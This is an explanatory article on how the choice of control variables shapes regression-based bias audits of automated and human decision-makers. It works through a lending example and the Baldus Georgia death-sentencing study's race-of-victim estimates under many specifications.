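# Choosing control variables in bias audits of AI systems, with the Baldus death penalty study as the worked case

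## What a controlled regression measures in a bias audit

A bias audit is a statistical check on whether a system that makes decisions about people treats some groups worse than others. The system can be a hiring filter, a credit model or an insurer's pricing algorithm, and the same methods work on human decision-makers such as employers and juries. Auditors compare the outcomes of decisions across groups defined by race, sex or another protected characteristic. The simplest result is the raw disparity, which is the difference in outcomes between groups before controlling for any other variables.

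Some audit rules require little more than a raw disparity. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which requires the auditor to compute the selection rate for each race and sex category and divide it by the rate of the most selected category. The result is called the impact ratio.

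When an audit finds a raw gap between two groups, the employer or lender usually replies that the groups differ in something that matters to the decision, such as experience or income, and that the system responded to that. To test this reply, the auditor runs a regression, which compares members of the two groups who are alike on certain recorded characteristics, called covariates or control variables. The gap that remains is the adjusted disparity. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes the standard audit of a pricing algorithm as a regression of the price on the protected characteristic and a set of legitimate rating factors, followed by a test of whether the coefficient on the protected characteristic is zero.

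The result of a controlled regression depends on which covariates it includes. Lawyers and statisticians argued over that choice at length in the 1980s, when courts considered David Baldus and colleagues' study of death sentences in Georgia, best known for a model with 39 nonracial covariates.

### An invented lender

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. The lender approves 90% of applicants in the high income band and 50% in the low income band, regardless of group.

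| Income band | Group A: applicants | Group A: approvals | Group B: applicants | Group B: approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Low | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 58 (58%) |

The raw disparity is 24 percentage points. The impact ratio is 58 divided by 82, or 0.71, which is below the four-fifths threshold that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. The gap is zero within each income band, so the disparity adjusted for income is also zero.

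Both figures are correct. The 24 points describe who ends up with a loan, and the zero describes how the lender treats two applicants in the same band. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, a 2024 paper that puts legal ideas of discrimination into mathematical form, gives a standard for each. Statistical parity requires the same expected predictions for every group, while conditional statistical parity requires them only among people with the same legitimate features. The invented lender fails the first standard and meets the second.

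No calculation on these 200 applications can settle whether the auditor should hold income constant, because the table is the same whether or not income is a legitimate control. The lender can argue that income bears on the ability to repay. A critic can answer that an income band is a crude guide to repayment, or that group B earns less because of discrimination elsewhere, so controlling for income treats the effects of that discrimination as a legitimate difference. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) counts a factor as legitimate if ethics, the law or both can justify it. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), which examines European non-discrimination law, leaves it to the courts to define the "reasonable factors to condition on".

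### Linear regression

With one covariate and two bands, a table is enough. With a dozen covariates most cells of the table would be empty, and the auditor needs a model. Linear regression, the most common kind, writes the outcome as a sum of terms and picks the coefficients that fit the data most closely. Let approval count as 1 and refusal as 0, let A be 1 for members of group A, and let H be 1 for the high income band. The invented data then give two equations:

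approval = 0.58 + 0.24 × A

approval = 0.50 + 0.00 × A + 0.40 × H

The coefficient on A is the disparity, and with a yes-or-no outcome it reads directly in percentage points: 24 without income in the model, zero with it. What happened to the 24 points follows from an identity that holds exactly in linear regression when one covariate enters:

raw gap = adjusted gap + (difference between the groups in the covariate × the covariate's coefficient)

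The share of high earners is 60 percentage points larger in group A, and a high income adds 40 points to the approval rate. Income therefore accounts for 0.60 × 40 = 24 points, which is the whole gap. Adding a covariate changes the linear estimate only if the covariate differs between the groups and is related to the outcome once group is in the model.

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US judges, describes a hypothetical lawsuit in which 40 female police officers earn $30,604 on average and 60 male officers earn $43,077. The women's expert regresses salary on sex alone and reports a shortfall of $12,373 (the averages actually differ by $12,473). The police department's expert points out that the men average 8.2 years of experience and the women 3.5, and adds experience to the model. Each year of experience is associated with $1,833 more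 in salary, so the 4.7-year difference accounts for about $8,600 of the gap, and the shortfall drops to $3,860.

Controls can also reveal a gap that the raw totals hide. Suppose the invented lender instead approved 75% of high-income and 50% of low-income applicants from group A, but 90% and 65% from group B. Both groups would still end up with 70 approvals out of 100, so the raw disparity would be zero, even though group A was 15 points behind in each income band. Group A's higher incomes would exactly offset its lower approval rates within each band. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association within subgroups vanishes or reverses in the total.

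*Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But breaking the same records down by stage and type of job revealed five disparities. The ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time ones, and pay gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The study describes the New York requirement as covering only overall selection rates, and an audit limited to those would have cleared the system. These breakdowns are simpler than a regression with many controls, but they also show that a raw gap of zero does not prove equal treatment.

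For prices, auditors often model the logarithm of the price, which turns the coefficient into a ratio. Huang and Hooker did this with quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, all for the same hypothetical driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record. Average premiums were 35.5% higher in zip codes with a non-white majority ($482 against $356), while the state's measure of insurance losses was only 11.6% higher there. After controlling for that measure and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, the remaining gap ranged from 9% at one insurer to 43% at another. The 35.5% figure pools all the companies, so it is not the uncontrolled gap for any one of them. When journalists first published the data, the insurance industry objected that an aggregate loss figure is a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk.

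### Logistic regression and the odds ratio

A linear model of a yes-or-no outcome has a defect: for some combinations of covariates it can predict a probability below zero or above one. Logistic regression avoids this by modelling the odds. As *Estimating Risk Ratios and Risk Differences*, a guide for medical researchers, defines them, odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A 50% chance is odds of 1, an 80% chance is odds of 4, and a 90% chance is odds of 9. Logistic regression sets the natural logarithm of the odds equal to a sum of the familiar kind. For the lender, with p as the probability of approval:

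ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁ × A + b₂ × H

Moving from group B to group A within an income band adds b₁ to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by e raised to the power b₁ (e is about 2.718). That factor is the odds ratio, the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other with the covariates held fixed. In the original loan data, a model with group alone gives b₁ = 1.19, for an odds ratio of 3.3. When income is added to the model, b₁ is zero and the odds ratio is 1, which corresponds to equal treatment. The coefficient on high income is 2.20, for an odds ratio of 9.

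An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, while a risk ratio divides their probabilities. Readers easily confuse the two and take an odds ratio of 4 to mean "four times as likely". If a system approves 80% of one group and 50% of another, the odds of approval are 4 and 1, so the odds ratio is 4, but the first group is only 1.6 times as likely to be approved. The two ratios are close when the outcome is rare. At rates of 0.4% and 0.1%, both are about 4. Sainani warns in *Odds Ratios* that reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio can greatly exaggerate an effect when the outcome is common. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, locate the problem in outcomes that occur in more than about 10% of cases. The Baldus study's much-quoted 4.3 is an odds ratio, and news paraphrases of such a figure need checking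 against the underlying rates.

The same odds ratio can also correspond to very different changes in probability, depending on the starting probability. An odds ratio of 4 raises a 50% chance to 80%, a 90% chance to about 97%, and a 1% chance to just under 4%. For this reason, the National Academies advise experts to compute the change in probability for each case in the data and report the average alongside the coefficient.

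### Two numbers that come with every regression

Regression output normally includes a p-value for each coefficient, which is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero by chance if the true value were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is not the probability that the system is fair. The American Statistical Association gave this warning in general form in a statement on p-values, which Retraction Watch covered in *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). The p-value also doesn't measure the size of a gap. In the police case, it rose to about 0.11 once experience entered the model, so the remaining $3,860 gap was no longer significant at the 5% level but was still more than a tenth of the average woman's salary.

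An insurer's pricing formula always returns the same quote for the same profile, so whatever the audit model leaves unexplained comes from its poor fit to the formula, not from chance. Huang and Hooker show that the usual standard errors, which are used to calculate p-values, can then be too large or too small. For the Illinois insurers, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. All 34 gaps remained significant after the correction, but smaller gaps might not.

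R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model accounts for, from 0 to 1. It is a poor measure of a model's quality, though people tend to read it as one. In the loan example, R-squared is 0.07 with group alone and only 0.19 with income added, even though the second model describes the lender's rule completely. The remaining variation is chance in individual applicants' outcomes within each band. A high R-squared does not show that the covariates are appropriate either, because a tainted measure of performance might predict salaries very well.

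### What makes up a specification

A specification is one complete set of analytic choices about which cases, outcome, covariates and type of model to use. Each choice can change the adjusted disparity. The lender's auditor has to decide whether to count withdrawn applications, whether the outcome is approval or loan size, whether to enter income in bands or in dollars, whether to include existing debts, and whether to use a linear or logistic model. With two options for each of these five choices, there are 32 possible specifications.

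Choosing an outcome can mean making an assumption about bias. The National Academies give the example of hourly workers' pay. If men and women freely choose their hours, the hourly wage is the right outcome. If the employer gives women fewer hours because they are women, the hourly wage leaves out part of the discrimination, so annual pay is better.

The form of the model also affects what a regression measures. In the police case, the women's expert ran a third regression that let the value of experience differ by sex. In that regression, a year on the job was worth $2,333 to a man and $1,521 to a woman. The earlier model used a single value for both, so experience counted as a neutral explanation even though, on this account, the way the department rewarded experience was part of the complaint.

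Even the group label can be a choice. Outside the mortgage market, US lenders generally may not record an applicant's race, so auditors often infer it from surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the coefficients then blend the true group effects, because each inferred group contains members of the others. The blending by itself pulls the estimated gaps towards the majority group, but errors that vary with neighbourhood can push the estimate in either direction.

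With so many choices open, an expert who wants a particular answer can look for a specification that gives it. The National Academies describe this incentive on both sides of a lawsuit. An expert who argues for an effect benefits from a specification with a p-value just under 5%, and an opponent benefits from one just over. The Academies suggest particular suspicion when a reported p-value is close to 5% and other specifications give very different p-values.

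## How the Baldus results moved as nonracial factors were added

In 1978 a Georgia jury sentenced Warren McCleskey, a black man, to death for shooting a white police officer during a furniture store robbery. McCleskey's lawyers argued in federal court that Georgia punished the killers of white people more severely than the killers of black people. In August 1983 they called David Baldus, a law professor at the University of Iowa, and the statistician George Woodworth to testify. The two had run many regressions on the same set of homicides, and the state's main expert, Joseph Katz, challenged their analysis. The court record therefore contains estimates of the race-of-victim effect under more than a dozen sets of covariates. This effect is the adjusted difference in death sentencing between white-victim and black-victim cases.

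### Two studies of the same courts

Baldus and Woodworth presented two overlapping studies. The earlier one, the Procedural Reform Study, covered defendants convicted of murder at trial between 1973 and 1978, plus a few who had pleaded guilty and received a death sentence. In *Petitioner's Post-Hearing Memorandum of Law*, the brief of McCleskey's lawyers, Stroup, Boger and colleagues (1983) reported 594 defendants and 113 death sentences. The researchers included every case they could find instead of sampling, but they had no measure of the strength of the evidence against the defendant. In *McCleskey v. Zant*, the district court's opinion, Forrester (1984) wrote that Baldus's preliminary analysis of these cases showed no effect of the defendant's race and a very unclear effect of the victim's.

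Most of the famous numbers come from the later Charging and Sentencing Study. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which campaigned against the death penalty, paid the study's expenses and left the analysis to Baldus. He had told the Fund beforehand that he doubted the study would find discrimination. It covered 2,484 people convicted of murder or voluntary manslaughter. Including manslaughter matters because a prosecutor who lets a defendant plead guilty to it rules out the death penalty, and a study of murder convictions alone would miss that decision. Neither study includes defendants whom juries acquitted or convicted of something less than manslaughter.

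Coding all 2,484 files would have cost too much, so the researchers drew a sample. They took every death sentence for which they could get records (127 of 128) and every life sentence that followed a penalty trial, the separate hearing at which a Georgia jury chose between life and death. They added 41% of the other life sentences and 35% of the manslaughter convictions, and made sure the sample covered all 42 of Georgia's judicial circuits. Stroup and colleagues and Baldus's own papers give the total as 1,066 cases, though Forrester gives 1,084 and describes lower sampling rates.

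A sample drawn this way overrepresents death sentences, which make up about 12% of its cases but 5% of those in the state. Weighting corrects for this. A manslaughter case drawn at a rate of 35% counts as 1/0.35, or about 2.9 cases, while a death sentence counts as one. With these weights, the 1,066 files represent roughly 2,484 defendants.

For each case, law students filled in a 42-page questionnaire, mostly from parole board files. It had 595 spaces for facts about the crime, the defendant, the victim and the evidence. Baldus then cut the more than 500 recorded items to 230 variables for analysis. He testified that he would expect these to explain who received a death sentence. So even the largest regressions rest on a judgment about which facts to leave out.

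### The raw gap

The unadjusted figures that Stroup and colleagues reported from the second study fit in four rows. The case counts are weighted.

| Defendant and victim | Cases | Death sentences | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 228 | 50 | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 745 | 58 | 8% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 1,438 | 18 | 1% |
| White defendant, black victim | 64 | 2 | 3% |

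Adding the rows by victim gives 108 death sentences in 973 white-victim cases, or 11.1%, and 20 in 1,502 black-victim cases, or 1.3%. The raw disparity is therefore just under 10 percentage points. The odds of a death sentence were 108 to 865 with a white victim and 20 to 1,482 with a black one, and dividing the first by the second gives a raw odds ratio of about 9.3. (Starting from the rounded rates of 11% and 1% would give 12, so the counts are worth using.)

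Adding the rows by defendant gives a death sentence rate of 7% for white defendants and 4% for black defendants. Yet among defendants who killed white people, black defendants were sentenced to death almost three times as often as white defendants. The overall rate for black defendants was lower because most of them had killed black victims, and those cases rarely ended in a death sentence. This is Simpson's paradox again, and it affects the first regression Baldus ran.

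### Fifteen estimates

Forrester attached to the opinion a table of the race-of-victim estimates that McCleskey's experts had introduced as evidence. All but the first come from weighted linear regressions, so they are in percentage points. The descriptions below combine that table with the lawyers' account of the exhibits. The last column gives the corresponding estimate for black defendants compared with white defendants.

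| Nonracial covariates, unless noted | Number | White victim | p-value | Black defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadjusted) | 0 | 10 | | −3 |
| Race of the other party only | 1 | 17 | .0001 | 10 |
| Killing during another felony | 1 | 9 | .0001 | 5 |
| Serious prior record | 1 | 17 | .001 | 10 |
| Both of these | 2 | 9 | .0001 | 5 |
| Nine-variable model | 9 | 7 | .001 | 4 |
| Nine statutory aggravating circumstances and prior record | 10 | 7 | .0014 | 4 |
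| 13-variable model | 13 | 6 | .001 | 5 |
| 14-variable model | 14 | 6 | .001 | 6 |
| Factors most strongly related to a death sentence | 44 | 7 | .0002 | 6 |
| Statutory aggravating circumstances and 75 others | 83 | 10 | .001 | 7 |
| 136-variable model | 136 | 7 | .01 | 6 |
| All the variables kept for analysis | 230 | 6 | .01 | 6 |
| The same number, from a second exhibit | 230 | 6 | .021 | 6 |
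| Enlarged model, after appellate review | 250 | 4 | .04 | 4 |

Statutory aggravating circumstances are facts listed in Georgia's death penalty law, such as killing a police officer or killing to avoid arrest. The unadjusted figure for black defendants appears in the opinion as −0.3, evidently an error, since the underlying rates of 4% and 7% differ by about 3 points.

Adding a control can widen a gap, as in the second row, where the race-of-victim effect rises from 10 points to 17. The identity from the loan example explains the increase. Black defendants made up 23% of white-victim cases and 96% of black-victim cases, a difference of −72 points. Holding the victim's race constant, a black defendant's risk of a death sentence was 10 points higher. The product is about −7, and 17 − 7 = 10. The raw comparison understated the effect of the victim's race because black defendants, who faced the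 higher risk, were concentrated in the black-victim cases.

The positive estimates for black defendants further down the table imply that the later regressions kept both race variables. If so, 17 points is a better starting point than 10 for judging how much the nonracial covariates changed the effect. Controlling for whether the killing occurred during another felony, such as a robbery, cut it from 17 points to 9. Controlling for a serious prior record left it at 17, and adding prior record to the felony variable left it at 9. A prior record helps to predict a death sentence, but it evidently differed too little between the two groups of cases to change the estimate.

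With nine or more covariates, the estimates range from 6 to 10 points with no clear trend, partly because the larger models don't simply add variables to the smaller ones. The 44-variable model used the factors most strongly associated with a death sentence, while the 83-variable model combined the statutory circumstances with 75 factors that the lawyers describe as mitigating. Baldus also used stepwise regression, in which a computer adds variables one at a time according to how much each improves the fit. A larger model can therefore omit an influential variable that a smaller one includes, so the rise from 7 points in the 44-variable model to 10 in the 83-variable model doesn't mean that adding 39 controls increased the disparity.

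The 250-variable model in the last row has 20 more covariates than the one before it, but it also changes the outcome from a death sentence at trial to a death sentence after the Georgia appeal courts had reviewed it. The decline from 6 points to 4 combines the two changes, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of it is due to the extra covariates.

Katz noted that the p-values rose from .0001 in the small models to about .02 in the large ones, and predicted that the effect would become statistically insignificant in a better model. Woodworth disagreed, and their dispute belongs in the discussion of tests for omitted factors.

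A coefficient of 6 points is also an average over cases with very different gaps. In one early exhibit, Baldus divided similar cases into four groups and found race-of-victim gaps of 1, 4, 15 and 25 points, while his regression gave a single figure of 9. When he ranked all the homicides by how aggravated they were, almost nobody in the lower five of eight groups received a death sentence, whatever the victim's race, so no gap could appear in those groups. Among black defendants in the 500 most aggravated cases, the gap was often wide. At the fifth of eight levels within those 500, which included McCleskey's case, 9 of 26 killers of white victims received a death sentence (35%), against 2 of 12 killers of black victims (17%). At the next level, the figures were 3 of 8 and 1 of 20. These groups are very small, but they show how a modest average gap could coexist with a large one among the defendants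 who were at risk of a death sentence.

### From 9.3 to 4.3

At the same hearing, Baldus also presented estimates from logistic regression, which he reported as "death odds multipliers", his name for odds ratios. The table also includes odds ratios without nonracial covariates, calculated from the published counts. The 13 is a Mantel-Haenszel estimate, a standard way of pooling odds ratios across groups, here black and white defendants.

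| Cases | Held constant | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All, weighted | Nothing | 9.3 |
| All, weighted | Race of defendant | 13 |
| Full sample, unweighted | Statutory circumstances and 75 other factors | 8.2 |
| Full sample | The 39 nonracial covariates | 4.3 |
| 354 selected cases, weighted | Nothing | 6.0 |
| 354 selected cases | 18 covariates built from the court's list | 4.3 |
| 354 selected cases, weighted | 19 of the 39 covariates | 6.5 |
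| 354 selected cases, weighted | All 39 covariates | 4.0 |

The well-known 4.3 is the fourth entry, from the 39-variable model. The US Supreme Court quoted it in its 1987 decision on McCleskey's appeal. The 4.3 two rows below it is based on a different set of covariates and fewer cases, and the match is a coincidence.

In the top half of the table, the odds ratio falls from 9.3 to 8.2 and then to 4.3, but the added controls may not explain the whole drop because the step to 8.2 also drops the weights. Oversampling death sentences would not by itself distort the odds ratio, since doubling their number in both victim groups doubles each group's odds and leaves the ratio unchanged. But the Georgia sample also included all the life sentences that followed a penalty trial and fewer than half of the others, and it was balanced by circuit. Prosecutors were more likely to seek penalty trials in white-victim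 cases, so leaving out the weights could change the ratio.

The odds ratios of 8.2 and 4.3 come from models with different lists of covariates, and the shorter list gave the smaller ratio. The number of covariates is therefore a poor measure of how much a model controls for. The 39 in the shorter list were chosen, in Baldus's words, as those "most important in the system", and a short list of strong predictors can account for more than a longer list with many weak ones. Odds ratios also shift when a model gains a predictor, even one spread evenly across the groups, a property called noncollapsibility.

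### The court's own model

The cleanest comparison comes from a specification that the court gave Baldus and Woodworth at the end of the hearing and called the Lawyers' Model. It was mostly a set of rules for choosing cases, rather than a list of variables to control for. A case qualified if the state had indicted the defendant for murder, the defendant was between 18 and 65, the evidence was strong, the crime had at least one statutory aggravating circumstance and further signs of seriousness, and none of a long list of mitigating facts was present.

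Baldus (1983) reports in *Affidavit of David C. Baldus* that only 31 of the 1,066 sampled cases met these rules. Those cases included 15 of the 128 death sentences, all 15 for killing white victims. Because a regression with 39 covariates cannot be run on 31 cases, Baldus relaxed the rules in stages. He first dropped some of the mitigating exclusions (66 cases), then dropped all of them (238), and finally lowered the required strength of evidence. The final sample of 354 cases represented 647 defendants and contained 97 death sentences.

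Restricting the analysis to 354 cases changed the results before any controls were added. In these cases, 23% of white-victim cases and 5% of black-victim cases ended in a death sentence. Compared with the whole study, the gap rose from 10 to 18 percentage points, while the odds ratio fell from 9.3 to 6.0. An analyst could therefore describe the restriction as increasing or reducing the disparity, depending on the measure.

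Baldus then ran two logistic regressions on these 354 cases with the same weights. The odds ratio was 4.0 (p = .03) with all 39 covariates and 6.5 (p = .001) with only the 19 that were significantly related to the outcome at the 10% level. The regressions differed only in their covariates, so dropping 20 apparently unimportant variables raised the odds ratio by more than half, to slightly above the raw value.

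A relevant variable can fail a significance test because it is rare. If only a few victims were mutilated, for example, a regression may not measure the effect of mutilation precisely, even if juries took it very seriously. Several such variables may matter together even if none is significant alone. However, a model with 39 covariates and two race variables has fewer than three death sentences per coefficient, which increases the risk of overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its data. Both odds ratios are imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the p-values, run from about 1.1 to 14 for the first and from about 2 to 20 for the second.

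These figures are also less authoritative than the hearing exhibits because they come from working drafts. Stroup and colleagues say that Baldus submitted an affidavit on the Lawyers' Model some weeks after the hearing, and they quote its finding of "persistent race of victim effects", but they do not repeat the two odds ratios. The two September drafts agree on the odds ratios, 4.0 and 6.5, but disagree on the matching linear estimates. One gives 11 points with all 39 covariates and 15 with the significant ones, while the other gives 15 and 12. A later table in that second draft gives 11 for all 39 covariates, so 11 is probably the right figure for the full list.

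In that later table, which covers the same cases, Baldus entered the court's criteria as 18 control variables and found a race-of-victim effect of 10 points. His own 39 covariates gave 11 points, as did all 57 variables together. The court's list and the list from one side's expert therefore gave nearly the same result, at least on the linear scale.

### What the 39 covariates were

Schedule 4 of a technical appendix to the hearing exhibits listed the 39 variables. McCleskey's lawyers called the model with these variables the "mid-range" model and said that Baldus and Woodworth had particular confidence in it. They added that Roger Burford, one of the state's own experts, also testified, as Baldus and Woodworth had, that a model of about this size was probably the best for measuring racial effects. Larger models contain many overlapping variables, which makes the separate coefficients harder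 to estimate.

Forrester, who found the model unacceptable, named several of its 39 covariates and, in a footnote, about a dozen that it lacked. The covariates he named include two statutory aggravating factors (one for endangering other people), hatred and jealousy as motives, and a combined variable for family, lover, liquor or barroom quarrels. The only measure of the strength of the evidence was whether the defendant had confessed, which was true in 26% of cases.

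The model left out whether:

- the killing arose from a fight, or was committed by a lover in a rage
- the defendant killed in a rage, was provoked, or lacked the intent to kill
- the victim provoked the defendant verbally
- the killer forced the victim to undress, the victim was found without clothes, or the body was mutilated
- the killing was unnecessary for carrying out the accompanying felony
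- the defendant left the scene or resisted arrest

Forrester considered whether the combined quarrel variable could stand in for the omitted variable on killings by enraged lovers, and pointed out that the two do not match. The quarrel variable applied to 1,246 weighted cases and the omitted one to 1,601. The model also left out whether the defendant had shown remorse or boasted about the killing, though both were on the questionnaire. McCleskey had reportedly boasted in jail.

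Each omission could have caused omitted-variable bias, but the list alone doesn't show that any did. Leaving out mutilation would inflate the race-of-victim effect if, after controlling for the other 39 covariates, mutilation made a death sentence more likely and was more common among white victims. If the confession variable and the statutory factors already captured the difference, adding mutilation would change little. The linear regressions with 230 variables, which drew on far more of the questionnaire, still gave a race-of-victim effect of 6 percentage points. This reduces the concern about these particular omissions, but it doesn't show what the odds ratio would have been had they been included.

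Baldus tested two further covariates in the affidavit drafts. Adding the defendant's socio-economic status to the 39 left the racial estimates virtually unchanged in regressions on the whole study. The other covariate was the type of defence lawyer. In the 354 cases, the race-of-victim effect was 23 points for defendants with court-appointed private lawyers and 5 points for those with other lawyers, such as hired lawyers or public defenders. The drafts call this a strong interaction, but a regression that tested the difference directly in the whole study put it at only 4 points (p = .26), so the evidence for it is weak.

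### The defendant's race

The race-of-victim effect was positive in every regression described so far, but the effect of the defendant's race depended heavily on the method. In the linear models in Forrester's table, black defendants were 4 to 10 points worse off with the victim's race held constant. In the logistic version of the 83-variable model, the odds ratio for black defendants was 1.4 and not significant. In the 354 selected cases, it was 1.4 with the court's 18 covariates, 0.71 with the 19 significant ones and 0.57 with all 39. The last two figures would mean lower odds of a death sentence for black defendants, but none of these three was significant.

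The raw counts suggest one reason the linear and logistic estimates of the effect of the defendant's race differed. Among defendants who had killed white people, the odds of a death sentence were 3.3 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Among those who had killed black people, they were about 0.4 times as high, a figure that depends on only two white defendants sentenced to death. A single coefficient for the defendant's race averages these opposing effects, and linear and logistic regression weight them differently. Stroup and colleagues acknowledged that the effect was strong in the linear analyses and "virtually disappeared" in the logistic ones. Baldus described it as marginal overall, though he thought that black defendants with white victims faced a real disadvantage.

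### Prosecutors and juries

A death sentence required several decisions in a row, and the choice of outcome variable determines which of them a regression measures. White-victim cases made up 39% of cases at indictment and 84% of those that ended in a death sentence. Stroup and colleagues trace most of that increase to prosecutors' decisions about whether to accept a plea to manslaughter and whether to ask for a penalty trial after a murder conviction.

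In both studies, Baldus estimated the second choice and the jury's decision separately. The figures are percentage points, with p-values in brackets. The reduced lists kept only the covariates significant at the 10% level.

| Decision and study | White victim, full list | White victim, reduced list | Black defendant, full list | Black defendant, reduced list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, Charging and Sentencing | 21 (.06) | 18 (.0001) | 9 (.42) | 14 (.002) |
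| Prosecutor, Procedural Reform | 12 (.01) | 13 (.0001) | 1 (.96) | 3 (.41) |
| Jury, Charging and Sentencing | | 5 (.37) | | −4 (.42) |
| Jury, Procedural Reform | | 6 (.42) | | −2 (.75) |

The full lists had 230 covariates in the first study named and 200 in the other. Baldus gave no full-list results for jury decisions because there were too few penalty trials to adjust for all the covariates at once.

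The estimate for prosecutors, 21 points, is more than three times the 6-point estimate for the system as a whole. The two are compatible because the 6 points average over thousands of defendants who never came close to a penalty trial, while the 21 points apply only to people already convicted of murder. The prosecutor estimate has a weaker p-value because it rests on fewer cases. With an estimate that large, the p-value of .06 is better read as a sign that 230 covariates leave too little data for a firm answer than as showing no significant effect, which is how Forrester read it. The 12-point estimate from the Procedural Reform Study is more precise, but that study could not control for the strength of the evidence.

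In the Lawyers' Model cases, prosecutors sought a death sentence after a murder trial in about 54% of white-victim cases and 26% of black-victim cases. Among the cases that reached a penalty trial, juries imposed death in 59% of white-victim cases and 50% of black-victim cases. With the 39 covariates held constant, the gap was 23 points for prosecutors (p = .02) and 11 for juries (p = .34). Most of the visible disparity therefore arose before a jury chose the sentence. The victim's race may still have influenced juries, however. If prosecutors took weaker white-victim cases to penalty trials, juries that treated every case alike should have imposed death less often in those cases than in black-victim cases, even after adjustment, unless the covariates captured the difference in strength.

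The results were even less stable when the study was narrowed to Fulton County, where McCleskey was tried. The county had only ten death sentences in the data, eight of them in cases with white victims. With 40 or 50 covariates, Baldus found no significant racial effect there. A stepwise model with 23 covariates showed that prosecutors were much less willing to accept pleas in white-victim cases and 20 percentage points more likely to seek a penalty trial, but its estimated effect for the whole process was slightly negative. Ten death sentences are too few to support a regression of that size, so the overall estimate is weak evidence either way.

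### Were the white-victim killings worse?

Katz suggested that the disparity might exist because the killings of white people were, on average, worse crimes. He took 266 cases from the Procedural Reform Study in which the killing had accompanied another serious felony. The victim was white in 196 of them and black in 70. Using Baldus's classification, he compared the two groups on each aggravating circumstance separately and found 25 that were significantly more common in one group. Of these, 23 were more common in white-victim cases and two in black-victim cases. Of the 13 mitigating factors that differed, 12 were more common in black-victim cases. Katz got similar results when he repeated the comparison for other statutory circumstances and then on the second study.

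This is strong evidence that the raw disparity overstates any difference in treatment between similar cases. It also agrees with the regressions, where the felony variable alone removed about half of the 17-point gap. It is weaker evidence about the gap that remains. Katz had taken the 25 factors from the study's own data, so he could have put them in a regression and measured how the race-of-victim effect changed. According to Stroup and colleagues, he admitted that he had run no analysis with controls that eliminated or even reduced the effect.

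Woodworth replied that he had compared white-victim and black-victim cases at similar levels of aggravation and still found disparities. If so, the higher average aggravation of the white-victim cases would not explain them. He also argued that overlap between race and the other variables would widen the margins of error and make a real effect harder to detect. Richard Berk, a sociologist who testified for McCleskey, agreed that Katz had not addressed the comparison between similar cases.

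Forrester was not persuaded. Woodworth treated two cases as similar if they had similar scores on an index built from the covariates in his model, so any aggravating fact missing from the model was also missing from the index. Having a white victim could then be a proxy for seriousness that the index did not measure. This objection is sound to a point, since Woodworth's comparison accounts only for the factors in his model. But Katz's count of 23 out of 25 does not show how much the omitted factors mattered, because it treats each factor separately and gives a trivial one the same weight as a decisive one.

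Katz also proposed a test of Baldus's theory. If Georgia required a worse crime before it would execute the killer of a black person, then the black-victim cases that ended in life sentences should be more aggravated than the white-victim ones. Katz found the opposite, which Forrester treated as direct but not conclusive evidence against the theory. But the test is flawed. Suppose the state required 6 points on a 10-point scale of seriousness for a white victim and 8 for a black victim, but most white-victim killings scored 4 or 5 and most black-victim killings 2 or 3. The black-victim cases that ended in life sentences would then be milder on average despite the higher threshold. Detecting a double standard requires comparing cases near the threshold, and most of the cases in an average over all life sentences are far below it.

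## Deciding which covariates are legitimate

Whether to control for a covariate depends on two questions. The causal question is how the covariate relates to the groups and to the outcome, which determines what controlling for it does to the estimate. The moral or legal question is whether the decision-maker may treat people differently because of it. Data help with the causal question but cannot settle the moral or legal one. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on what demographic mix generative AI systems should produce, points out that a fairness test that compares groups "given Z" does not justify the choice of Z. The justification has to come from the law or knowledge of the field.

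Killing someone during an armed robbery made a death sentence in Georgia more likely, and such killings more often had white victims. State law listed armed robbery as a ground for a death sentence, so a jury could properly consider it. A defendant's poverty might also have raised the risk of a death sentence and differed between cases with white victims and cases with Black victims. A regression adjusts for poverty in the same way as for robbery, but no law made poverty a reason to execute anyone.

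### Confounders, mediators, colliders, proxies and tainted variables

Five terms describe the main ways a covariate can relate to group and outcome.

| Role | Definition | Example from sentencing | Example from lending or hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Influences both the group a case falls into and the outcome | A robbery, if robbers more often kill white people and juries punish robbers more harshly | The year of a loan application, if group B's share of applicants has grown while the lender has tightened its standards |
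| Mediator | Lies on the path from group to outcome | The prosecutor's decision to seek a death sentence, if the victim's race influences it | Income, if discrimination at work lowers group B's pay |
| Collider | Is influenced by the group and by some other factor | A conviction, if it depends on the victim's race and on the strength of the evidence | A job interview, if it depends on sex and on unrecorded skill |
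| Proxy | Tracks the group closely but has little bearing on the merits | The victim's neighbourhood | The applicant's surname |
| Tainted variable | Is partly a product of discrimination | A prior record, if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct | A performance rating from a biased supervisor |

Controlling for a confounder removes a difference in outcomes that group membership did not cause. A regression that left out the robbery variable would attribute some of the effect of robbery to the victim's race, an error called omitted-variable bias.

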